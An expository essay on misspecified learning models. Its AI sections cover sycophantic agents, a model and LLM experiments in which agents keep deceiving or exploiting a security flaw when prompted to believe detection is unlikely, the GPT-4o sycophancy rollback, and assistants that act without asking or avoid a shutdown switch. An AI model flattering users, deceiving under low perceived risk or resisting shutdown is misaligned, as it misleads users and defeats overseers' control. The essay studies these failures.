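| Share of honest answers | Best-fitting t | Expected approval of agreement (true rate 0.6) | Expected approval of honesty (true rate 0.9) | Choice that looks better |
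|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Agree |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Agree |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Be honest |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Be honest |

An agent that is honest 10% of the time still prefers to agree, but its data now conflict with its model. In 1,000 answers it gives about 100 honest ones, expects users to approve of 45 and sees them approve of about 90. The gap is nine standard deviations, so even a crude test of fit would reject the model. The agent runs no such test. It only compares values of t with one another, and 0.55 fits best because 900 agreements outweigh 100 corrections. Its preference is the same as at 0% honesty, but the error now comes from unused evidence rather than an untried option. The agent stops preferring to agree only if more than 20% of its answers are honest.

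The agent's initial policy also matters. If it begins by always being honest, it learns t = 0.1 and wrongly concludes that users would approve of only 10% of agreements. This belief is as false as the sycophantic agent's belief about honesty, but it does no harm because honesty is the better choice.

### Changing the rewards and changing the model

Reducing approval of agreement frees the agent much more effectively than increasing approval of honesty. If users approved of every honest answer, an agent that always agrees would still expect 40% approval for honesty, because it would never observe the increase. An agent that was honest 10% of the time would also remain stuck, since the share of honest answers needed to escape would fall only from 20% to about 17%. But if approval of agreement fell to 40%, the agent would see this in its own record, learn t = 0.4, expect 60% approval for honesty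 and switch.

Xu and colleagues prove that only honesty can persist in this model if users approve of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. An agent that knew both approval rates would be honest whenever honesty had the higher rate.

A wider hypothesis class would also help. Suppose the agent could estimate the two approval rates separately. If it always agreed, it could still be wrong about honesty, because it would have no data on honest answers. But making 10% of its answers honest would be more than enough, because after a hundred honest answers it would know that users approve of about nine in ten of them. The one-parameter agent has too little experience of honesty, and its model leads it to misinterpret the experience it gets.

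Neither remedy makes the agent optimize for accuracy. If users approved of 60% of agreements and only 40% of honest answers, an agent that knew those rates exactly would agree every time. Learning more about approval would not correct this, because the fault would be in using approval as the reward.

### Where random exploration leads

The agents above choose whatever looks best at the moment. Many practical learning programs instead explore by Thompson sampling. At each step, the program picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the probability it currently assigns to each, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. An unsure agent therefore tries different actions. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out what happens when there are two actions and two hypotheses, both of which may be false.

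The result depends on which hypothesis better fits the data from each action. In what Dai and colleagues call the self-confirming case, each hypothesis fits better when the agent takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The agent then becomes certain of one hypothesis and eventually takes the same action forever. Its starting beliefs and early luck determine which hypothesis it settles on. Both outcomes are Berk-Nash equilibria, and the agent can end up in the worse one.

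The sycophantic agent fits this case if its only hypotheses are t = 0.6 and t = 0.1. Suppose it starts with equal confidence in each. If it agrees first and the user approves, the odds move to 6 to 1 in favour of t = 0.6, and the agent will agree on the next question with probability 6/7. If it is honest first and the user approves, the probability of t = 0.6 falls to 4/13, and the agent becomes more likely to be honest. The randomness gives the agent a chance to find the better behaviour, but it explores less as it grows confident in one hypothesis, and it may stop before it has learned enough.

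An agent's data can also count against whatever it is currently doing. Suppose users approve of 10% of agreements and 40% of honest answers. While the agent agrees, its data favour t = 0.1, which makes honesty look better. While it is honest, its data favour t = 0.6, which makes agreement look better. Dai and colleagues prove that in such a self-defeating case the agent's beliefs never settle, even with unlimited data, and the agent keeps using both actions.

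They find both patterns in a firm that learns about demand from its own sales while misjudging how strongly customers react to price. A firm that overestimates the reaction can get stuck at one price permanently, while a firm that underestimates it can alternate between a high and a low price forever. At the high price, the alternating firm sells less than either of its hypotheses predicts, which favours the hypothesis that recommends the low price. At the low price, it sells more than either predicts, which favours the other hypothesis. The constant switching costs the firm money, but it shows an observer that something is wrong, whereas a firm stuck at the wrong price gives no such sign.

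### A risk the agent cannot believe in

Xu and colleagues have a second model, in which the agent's experience contradicts its beliefs from the start. The agent can deceive, which pays 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it, or it can be honest, which always pays 10. If the probability of detection is r, deception pays on average

100(1 − r) − 100r = 100 − 200r

This is more than 10 only if r is below 0.45.

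Suppose the true risk of detection is 0.8, but the agent cannot believe in any risk above 0.1. Deception loses 60 on average, so the agent's regret is 70 each time it deceives. Its best-fitting belief is 0.1, the permitted value nearest the truth, and with that belief it expects to gain 80. In 50 attempts it expects at most 5 detections and sees about 40, yet it keeps deceiving. Unlike an agent that always agrees, and so has never seen how users respond to honesty, this agent sees evidence against its belief but cannot raise its estimate above 0.1. Stricter monitoring that raised the true risk to 0.9 would not change its behaviour.

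The outcome is different if the agent can believe the risk is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. If it keeps deceiving, its estimate of the risk rises to 0.6 and it stops deceiving. If it is always honest, it gets no data about the risk and may hold any belief in that range, so its honesty can depend on an untested belief that the risk is high. Xu and colleagues call this brittle alignment. If the agent can only believe that the risk is above 0.9, it is honest whatever the true risk is.

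From this they conclude that developers should shape what an agent is able to believe, a strategy they call subjective model engineering. They suggest, for example, giving an agent a separate risk-assessment component that cannot report low risk, or training it on more examples of failure and caution. This works in their model, but the pessimistic agent stays honest, and the overconfident one keeps deceiving, because neither can learn from experience. Undetected deception still earns ten times as much reward as honesty, so the pessimistic agent would start to deceive if the block on optimistic beliefs failed and it discovered that the true risk was low. The strategy also requires developers to know in advance which beliefs are dangerous, and it leaves the agent wrong wherever the risk is low.

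### Experiments with six language models

Xu and colleagues tested both models on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano, all released in 2024 or 2025. They did not retrain these systems, so any learning came from the prompt, which at each step included the ten most recent choices and their results.

In the first experiment, a simulated user always stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model either agreed or corrected the user. It then received a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1. The researchers prompted it to maximise this score and to check the history to see what had earned reward. They varied the approval rates for the two choices over a 10 by 10 grid. For each pair of rates, they ran ten trials of 50 steps and measured how often the model agreed in the last ten steps of each trial.

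The results largely matched the theory. When users usually approved of honesty and usually disapproved of agreement, the models almost always corrected them. In the reverse situation, the models nearly always agreed with users. When users usually approved of both, the results varied widely between trials, and some models got stuck agreeing. When users usually disapproved of both, the models switched back and forth most often.

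A simpler habit could produce the same pattern. A language model might repeat a choice that has mostly scored 1 and abandon one that has mostly scored 0. It would then stay with whichever choice it tried first if both usually score 1, and keep switching if both usually score 0. The model would not need to believe that approval of agreement and approval of honesty must add up to one. Xu and colleagues assumed that earlier training had led the models to confuse satisfaction with agreement, but they did not measure this. They could have tested it more directly by having a model only agree for a while and then asking how often it expected a correction to win approval.

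They also compared the models with an ideal agent that already knows both approval rates, and the models did not behave like that agent. This result does not rule out a learner with a sound model that had explored too little, as in an ordinary self-confirming equilibrium.

The second experiment used the deception payoffs. The choices were to exploit a security weakness or to report it, and the true risk of detection ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each trial again lasted 50 steps. This time the researchers set the range of beliefs through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a conversation:

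| Instructions in the system prompt | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| A hacker who puts the risk below 10% | Exploited nearly every time, even when detection was certain |
| An uncertain decision-maker who estimates risk from experience, within limits of 10% and 60% | Exploited less as the risk rose, but often did not stop fully above 45% |
| A cautious researcher who puts the risk above 90% | Almost never exploited, even when there was no risk |

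All six models showed this pattern, but the first prompt told the language model that it would "rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that continued to exploit after repeated detection was therefore following its instructions. The third prompt stated that safety was the model's highest priority, so it changed the model's goal as well as its estimate of risk. The experiment shows that a prompt can make these models disregard evidence they are given. Because the researchers supplied the beliefs, it cannot show that training gives language models fixed beliefs of this kind, or that such beliefs cause the deception other researchers have observed.

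### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A case of sycophancy at OpenAI shows that approval can mislead developers too. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company withdrew it within days.

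OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

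Before release, OpenAI ran the model on sets of test questions, including tests of its behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking with the model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. It released the model on the basis of the positive results, despite the testers' unease.

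The release was complete on Friday, April 25. Over the next two days, staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests could not independently check the new reward signal, because both measured whether users liked the answers. If the model had become more flattering but no more helpful, users might still have preferred it, and the test results would have looked just as good. The expert testers provided a different kind of evidence, because they judged the model against OpenAI's published behaviour principles, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. OpenAI did not act on their unease, which was part of the evidence it needed, and a direct test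 for sycophancy would have supplied more.

In the trap that Xu and colleagues describe, the agent would win more approval by being honest but never finds this out. OpenAI's case was probably different, because the company's account suggests that agreeable answers sometimes did win more approval. If so, a model that predicted its users' reactions perfectly would have flattered them too. It was OpenAI that held a false belief, that an update users liked in short trials was a better one.

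OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to the judgement of people who try out a model. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This weighting should help with flattery that users tire of or come to regret, but it would do less about flattery they continue to enjoy.

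## An overconfident worker whose model passes its own tests

An agent that agrees with users 90% of the time could find its mistake by comparing its forecasts with its records. That check fails when an agent's own behaviour makes its results match a false belief's predictions. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) describes a worker who overrates her own ability. When her output disappoints her, she blames her circumstances, adjusts her effort accordingly, does worse and blames them even more. She ends up with a false belief about her circumstances that correctly predicts her average output.

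### How the worker learns the wrong lesson

In the model, output depends on the worker's effort, her ability, her circumstances and random noise. Her circumstances are anything outside her that affects both how much she produces and how much effort is worthwhile. She sees her output but not its separate causes. She is certain about her ability, and wrong, and she uses Bayes' rule to learn about her circumstances. In one version, her average output is

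ability + circumstances − L(effort − circumstances)

L is the output she loses when her effort does not match her circumstances, so she sets her effort equal to what she believes her circumstances are.

Suppose L squares the mismatch, and the worker's ability and circumstances are both 1. The best effort is then 1, which produces 2 on average. The worker believes her ability is 1.24. At first she judges her circumstances correctly, so she chooses an effort of 1 and expects to produce 2.24, but produces only 2.

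If she keeps her effort at 1 for a long time, she will conclude that her circumstances are 0.8, because 1.24 + 0.8 − 0.2² = 2. This belief is false but does no harm while her effort stays the same. But an effort of 1 now looks too high to her, so she lowers it to 0.8. She expects her output to rise to 2.04, but it falls to 1.96. The value of her circumstances that best explains this is about 0.73, and when she lowers her effort to match, her output falls to 1.92. Her effort keeps falling in smaller steps until it settles at 0.6, where she expects an output of 1.24 + 0.6 = 1.84 and produces 2 − 0.4² = 1.84.

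| Believed ability (truth: 1) | Believed circumstances, and effort (best: 1) | Predicted output | Actual output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.16 | 0.8 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| 1.24 | 0.6 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| 0.76 | 1.2 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.04 |

Overrating her ability by 0.24 instead of 0.16 doubles the worker's error about her circumstances and quadruples her loss. The model requires that a small increase in mismatch always reduces output by less than the increase itself. With a squared loss, this holds only for mismatches below 0.5. If she overrated her ability by more than 0.25 in this illustration, no belief about her circumstances would match her results, and she would grow more and more pessimistic.

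In the model itself, the worker adjusts her effort after every observation. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, her beliefs still converge with probability one to the point where predicted and actual output agree, a Berk-Nash equilibrium. By contrast, the firm that Dai and colleagues describe can switch between two prices forever.

### When overconfidence does the most harm

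In this model, a mistake that reduces the worker's output more leads her further from the truth instead of helping her notice it sooner. The more her wrong effort reduces her output, the worse she must believe her circumstances are to explain the result. Suppose she overrates her ability by 0.1. If each unit of mismatch reduces output by about half a unit, she misjudges her circumstances by about 0.2 and loses 0.1 units of output. If each unit of mismatch reduces output by 0.9, she misjudges them by about 1 and loses 0.9.

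Underrating her ability does much less damage, as the last row of the table shows. A worker who does better than she expected attributes this to her circumstances and works harder than they warrant. This lowers her output, which brings her belief about her circumstances back towards the truth. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in this version her loss is always smaller than the amount by which she underrates herself, whereas an overconfident worker's loss can be any multiple of her error.

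Overconfidence can also make the worker give up too soon. Suppose she could take another job that pays the equivalent of 1.9. A realistic worker would stay and produce 2. The overconfident worker, who believes her ability is 1.24, stays at first because she expects 2.24, but she leaves the better job once her expectations have fallen to 1.84.

In some jobs the error does no harm. If output depends only on effort and the team's total ability, a worker who overrates herself by 0.24 comes to underrate her colleagues by the same amount. She cannot separate her own ability from theirs, and this helps her because the two errors cancel. She gets the total right and chooses the best effort.

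The result holds even if the worker starts out unsure of her ability. Heidhues and colleagues analyze a version in which she also observes her own contribution to the output, but sees it as larger than it is. She becomes overconfident by learning, and then misjudges her circumstances exactly as before. It is plausible that she would overestimate her contribution, because when researchers asked married couples what share of the chores each of them did, the answers usually added up to more than 100%.

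*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2022) reports that overconfident participants in the laboratory repeatedly chose poor actions, misread the results and formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, as the theory predicts.

### What her own data can show

The worker could test her model by checking whether the differences between her actual and predicted output look like ordinary noise. Heidhues and colleagues prove that her model would pass this test even with infinite data, because her average prediction is right once her beliefs have settled.

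Her mistake is an untried-option error, because it concerns what would happen if she chose a different effort. She knows that more output is better, so her represented reward is correct, but her action representation is wrong. At an effort of 0.6, she believes that raising her effort to 1 would cut her output from 1.84 to 1.68, when it would actually raise her output to 2. If someone made her alternate between the two efforts, no single value for her circumstances would fit both sets of results, and her model would fail the test. She would then have the evidence she needs, but it would help her only if she used it to question her ability.

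### Attention that protects an error

A person may also have the right data but not look at them. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) studies people who notice only what they believe matters for their decisions. Such a person drops her model if, as the data she notices accumulate, they become infinitely less likely under it than under the correct model. Her error persists if she can pay attention in a way that she believes is good enough for her decisions but that misses the evidence against her model.

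Their example is a patient who takes a useless cold medicine. Suppose she recovers quickly from 60% of colds whether or not she takes it, but is certain that without it she would recover quickly from only 30%. She is unsure how well the medicine works, so she keeps track of the colds she treats and correctly learns that she recovers quickly from 60% of them. If a quick recovery is worth $50 to her, she values the medicine at 0.3 × $50 = $15 and pays $10 for it. She sees no reason to keep track of untreated colds, because she thinks she already knows how often she recovers quickly from them.

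In the model, this patient can also see how other people's colds turn out, so the data are available to her. Her error is that she leaves this evidence unused, and Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume that full attention would expose it. She would also have been better off knowing less, because if she had been unsure about both recovery rates, she would have tracked both and found them equal. This is one reason a newcomer to an organisation may catch a mistake that experienced staff overlook. Delegating can keep such a mistake hidden, because a person who asks an assistant or an algorithm only the questions she thinks matter may never discover that they are the wrong questions.

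The theory also predicts that models that leave out something important will survive more easily than models with needless distinctions. Someone who wrongly thinks that a detail matters will track it and can find out that it makes no difference, but someone who wrongly thinks that it doesn't matter will not track it, and so is less likely to discover the mistake.

### Dropping a model when it fails a test

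Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, study an agent that tests its model. A central bank has several models of the economy and suspects that all of them are wrong. It sets policy with one model at a time and updates that model's estimates as data arrive. It also runs a Lagrange multiplier test for signs that the estimates need to change faster than gradual drift would explain. When a model fails, the bank picks another at random, and it can weight the choice toward models that have forecast well.

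Each model can pass, because the bank's policy affects the economy and each model can adapt to the data that its own use produces. The winner is therefore the model that most rarely drifts away from its own self-confirming equilibrium. If the bank is equally likely to pick either of two models after a failure, then in the long run

time using model 1 ÷ time using model 2 ≈ exp((V₁ − V₂)/ε)

V measures how unlikely a run of shocks is to make the bank reject a model, and ε is how strongly each new observation moves the estimates. Suppose V is 0.05 for one model and 0.03 for another. The bank uses the first model about seven times as much as the second when ε is 0.01, and about 22,000 times as much when ε is 0.002. A false model can have the higher V, for instance because the bank can estimate it more precisely.

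Cho and Kasa give an example where testing works and one where it does not. In both, a central bank wrongly believes it can lower unemployment by raising inflation. Only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, and the public comes to expect whatever inflation the bank aims for. The bank settles at 5% inflation with no reduction in unemployment, when zero inflation would be best.

In the first example, the bank also has a model with no such trade-off. After an unusual run of shocks, it rejects the trade-off model, switches to the other one and keeps inflation near zero. Cho and Kasa estimate that it would reject this second model only about once in 300,000 periods. A bank that instead averages the two models, weighting them by Bayes' rule, becomes convinced that the trade-off exists and keeps inflation high.

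In the second example, the bank has only two versions of the trade-off model. One treats unemployment as depending on inflation, and the other treats inflation as depending on unemployment. The second version is further from the truth and, with the researchers' settings, leads to twice as much inflation. But the bank rejects it much less often, because unemployment varies more than inflation and so gives a more precise estimate of the slope. As a result, the bank uses the worse model nearly all the time. A test based on economic outcomes would have favoured the first version.

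### Comparing a model with a rival

The worker may keep her wrong model even if she can compare it with the correct one. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) studies an agent who switches to a rival model only when it fits the observed data sufficiently better than the current one. The agent can keep a wrong model even with infinite data and even when the rival is true. Ba shows that this depends on how accurately the wrong model predicts outcomes once behaviour has settled, and on how tightly the agent's starting beliefs cluster around that point.

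The worker who believes her ability is 1.24 shows why both conditions matter. Suppose her rival model has the correct ability of 1 and treats her circumstances as unknown. Once she has settled at an effort of 0.6, the rival can also predict her output of 1.84, since 1 + 1 − 0.4² = 1.84. More data at that effort will not help her choose between the models. Only data from before she settled, when she tried several levels of effort, can favor the rival. She has no such data if she was almost certain from the start that her circumstances were 0.6.

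Ba also finds that a simple wrong model with entrenched starting beliefs can be harder to dislodge than a complex correct one. A complex model spreads its probability over many possibilities, so it can predict the early data worse than a simple model that happens to start near the right forecasts.

### Judging a model by what it earns

Cho and Kasa's second example suggests judging models by their results. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) does this with a large population in which models that lead to higher payoffs spread. A small group adopts a wider model, fits it to everyone's past data and acts on it. The old model persists if the wider one fits no better, or if the wider one fits better but leads to actions with lower payoffs.

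Their tax example shows how a better fit can lead to a worse choice. People choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5, which costs them 0, 0.5 or 1.38. Their income equals their effort plus noise. The tax rate is one sixth on income up to about 5.3 and eleven twelfths on income above that. After tax and the cost of effort, they keep on average about 2.50, 2.80 or 2.60, so 4 is the best choice.

Most people in the example wrongly think the tax is a flat share of income. They expect a rate of about 21% and choose 5. The group with the wider model allows for a rate that rises smoothly with income. Its members learn from people who chose 5, whose incomes are close to where the rate jumps. They therefore see a steep rise and assume it applies at every income. They choose 3, earn less than everyone else and die out.

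Fudenberg and Lanzani also prove that every self-confirming equilibrium survives, because no model can fit the data better than one that already fits perfectly. The overconfident worker's resting point is one such equilibrium. Survival requires only that one possible course of events leads back to the old behaviour, so the result is weaker than it sounds. A colleague with a wider model could explain the same output by the worker's true ability and circumstances, raise her effort to 1 and earn more, but the theorem shows that the data do not require this.

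When agents compete, false beliefs can even increase their earnings. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, describe players who think the outcome of a game depends only on their own strategy. These players act as if they had committed to a strategy in advance, and when their opponents adapt to it, they can earn more than players with a correct model.

### Forecasting one's own beliefs

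An agent can also check its reasoning by predicting its future beliefs. In *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, Bohren and Hauser (2023) call a model introspection-proof if the agent correctly forecasts how often it will reach each belief. Such an agent will never see anything inconsistent with its model, even with infinite data.

A biased way of reading evidence can pass this test only if the agent's beliefs after seeing the evidence average to its belief beforehand. In one example, a manager who wants to think well of himself judges workers' ability from test scores. He reads scores from his own demographic group too generously because this raises his opinion of his own ability. Suppose he starts by giving every worker a 50% chance of high ability, and his group makes up half the workforce. If his judgements average 60% for his own group and 50% for the other, they average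 55% overall, and he could notice that something is wrong. If he marks the other group down to 40%, the overall average is 50% again, and his forecast of his own judgements can be accurate.

The need to avoid detection limits how far the manager can favour his own group, but it also makes him unfair to the other one. Bohren and Hauser find that many common biases cannot pass this test, but his would. Someone who could measure the workers' ability independently would see that he rates equally able workers differently depending on their group.

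### Agents that distrust their own models

All these tests start from a model that the agent trusts until something goes wrong. Another approach is to build agents that never fully trust their models. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies players who have a set of models but fear that none of them is correct. For a single model q, a standard way to express this fear is to value a choice at

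min over p of [expected payoff under p + λ D(p, q)]

The agent considers every alternative p to its model q and adds a penalty of λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q. It values a bet at the lowest total of expected payoff and penalty. A small λ means little trust in the model. Suppose q gives a bet an even chance of paying 100 or nothing, and λ is 50. The total is lowest when p gives a 12% chance of winning. The expected payoff is then about 12 and the penalty about 16, so the agent values the bet at 28 instead of 50 and would prefer a certain 30.

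In Formenti's equilibrium, each player's choice is best by a cautious standard of this kind, and nothing the player observes contradicts their models. Such an equilibrium exists whenever the measure of distance between models is continuous, and better feedback shrinks the set of behaviour that can persist. But some ordinary Nash equilibria in which players randomise no longer qualify, and making players more cautious does not change the set of equilibria in a consistent direction. Players' models can also be false about anything the players do not observe.

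Infra-Bayesianism is a framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment. To motivate it, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that no agent can have an exact model of a world more complex than itself, and that a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses don't include the truth may never predict well. Suppose a coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. By the end of each long run, an agent that assumes the coin has a fixed bias will assign a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop appearing.

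An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each choice by its worst expected payoff across the set. The hypothesis can therefore describe the parts of the world the agent understands and leave the rest open. The essay illustrates the benefit with two questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. A skilled predictor called Omega picks one of the questions, and a player may bet on its answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong.

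Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance whichever question Omega picks, so he expects to gain 5 cents a round. But Omega picks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would get both right, which happens a quarter of the time, and he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, includes the possibility that Omega chooses this way in her set of hypotheses. Every bet then has a negative expected value in the worst case, so she refuses to play.

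If the truth lies within her set, Ingrid's expected payoff cannot be lower than the worst case she calculated. In exchange for this guarantee, she earns less than she could when conditions are better than that. If Omega picked questions at random, for example, she would miss out on 5 cents a round. Someone also has to choose the set, which may leave out the truth if it is too narrow or rule out every useful action if it is too wide.

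One reader of the essay questioned whether learning requires an exact model, since a learner can sometimes identify a rule that it could not compute in general. Another replied that such cases are mostly contrived. They added that an exact description of the universe could not plausibly be in any hypothesis class that people could specify and an agent could learn.

Caution could keep the overconfident worker at an effort of 0.6. Suppose she stops being certain of her ability and considers two explanations for producing 1.84 at that effort. Either her ability is 1.24 and her circumstances are 0.6, or both are 1. Raising her effort to 1 would produce 1.68 if the first is true and 2 if the second is. If she considers only the worst case for the next period, she will stay at 0.6, because she knows it produces 1.84 and an effort of 1 might produce only 1.68. Trying an effort of 1 for a while would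 lower her output by at most 0.16 per period and would show her which explanation is right.

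## An assistant whose list of possible human goals leaves out the true one

The overconfident worker can correct herself only by trying a different level of effort, but an assistant that works for someone else can ask what that person wants. Some researchers hope to keep AI systems under human control this way, because an assistant that is unsure what people want has a reason to consult them and to let them stop it. But if its list of possible goals leaves out the true one, ordinary learning can make it nearly certain of a false one, and it then has little reason to ask.

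### Why an uncertain assistant lets a person stop it

In an assistance game, a person and a machine both aim to maximise the person's reward. Only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it from what she says and does. Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. An action available to the machine is worth U to the person, but the machine has only a probability distribution over U. It can take the action at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

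A person who always judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The advantage of waiting over the machine's next best option is then

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }

The first term is the value waiting adds compared with switching off, and the second is the harm it prevents compared with acting. Both are positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

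Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, and waiting is worth 0.6. If the person misjudges the action 1% of the time, waiting is worth

0.6 × 0.99 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.01 × (−2) ≈ 0.59

which is still much better than acting.

A machine has reason to let a person decide whether to switch it off only if her decision is evidence about what is good for her. A machine that treated the off switch as a random event would gain nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. In their model, the machine has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain about what is good for the person, and less when she is less reliable. They conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident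 one will be of little use. They left the effects of a misspecified model to later work.

### How learning removes the reason to ask

Suppose an assistant manages a woman's files and is considering deleting an old folder. It has two hypotheses about what she wants. The first, with an initial probability of 0.6, is that she wants free storage space, which would make deleting the folder worth +1. The second, with an initial probability of 0.4, is that she wants to keep a record of everything, which would make deleting it worth −2. In fact, she wants to keep whatever she could not replace. The folder contains the only copies of her family photographs, so the true value of deleting it is −2.

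The assistant watches her delete ten duplicate files. If each deletion is twice as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, the odds favouring the first hypothesis increase from 1.5 to 1,536, and its probability passes 0.999. The assistant has updated correctly and its predictions have come true, but it is wrong about her goal because its list did not include the true hypothesis, that she deletes what she can replace.

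| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.586 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.989 |

When the assistant assigns a probability above about 0.995 to the action being good, it acts without asking. It expects that if it waited, the woman would block a good action by mistake more often than she would prevent a bad one. Acting would be the right choice if its belief were true, but the belief is false and she loses 2. If the assistant had waited, she would have lost 0.02 on average.

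This is an untried-option error, because her answer would be informative. She is 99 times as likely to refuse a bad action as a good one, so one refusal would cut the assistant's odds that she wants the folder deleted from 999 to 1 to about 10 to 1. A second, independent refusal would cut them to about 1 to 10. But an assistant that asked only once and then used its own judgement would delete the folder even if she refused, because it would still be 91% sure that she wanted it deleted.

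*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) makes a similar point with an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, Alice. The assistant believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answers are always right. If a fraction ε of her answers are misleading, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Neth accepts that this can be reasonable if the assistant's starting beliefs are reasonable. But assistants that are uncertain about the reward appealed to designers because designers do not know how to write down the right one, and the right starting beliefs about rewards are presumably just as hard to write down.

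### When the person's instructions change nothing

A missing hypothesis can also make an instruction impossible to understand. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and then decides whether to obey. When people sometimes give poor orders, a robot with a correct model can serve them better than one that always obeys.

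The robot scores an action by multiplying each of its features, such as speed or safety, by a learned weight and adding the results. Suppose a robot can serve no coffee, one cup or two cups, and the only feature it knows is the amount of coffee. A positive weight makes two cups the best choice, and a negative weight makes none the best. No weight makes one cup the single best choice, so the robot has no reason to prefer serving one cup, however often its owner orders it. If the robot also had a feature for how well its owner sleeps, it could explain the order.

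In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of the features obeyed less often than they should have, and they could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than robots with the correct model and eventually served people just as well. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

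*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an assistant whose reward formula may contain a programming mistake. The assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ describes the person's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the assistant values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person recommends. In 5% of all cases, the assistant has the faulty formula and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. This amounts to an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than she could gain in the other cases.

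An off switch does not help, because the faulty assistant prefers to continue under either value of θ. When the person tells it to stop, it can only conclude that she has made one of her rare mistakes. Her orders conflict with its model, which is evidence that the model is wrong, but the assistant has no hypothesis that would let it conclude this. The failure is therefore an unused-evidence error.

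Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the assistant to obey a shutdown order. The person can now recommend the safe action and shut the assistant down if it disobeys, which gives her an average reward of 0.9. But the faulty version avoids the situation in which the switch works if it can. The designers could make the reward for shutting down equal to what the assistant expects from continuing. It would then accept shutdown if avoiding the switch slightly reduced its reward, but it would still avoid the switch for even a trivial benefit. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the reward formula and the starting beliefs are wrong.

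### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that uncertainty about goals cannot keep a very capable AI under control, because the AI can resolve the uncertainty without giving up control. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and helped develop assistance games.

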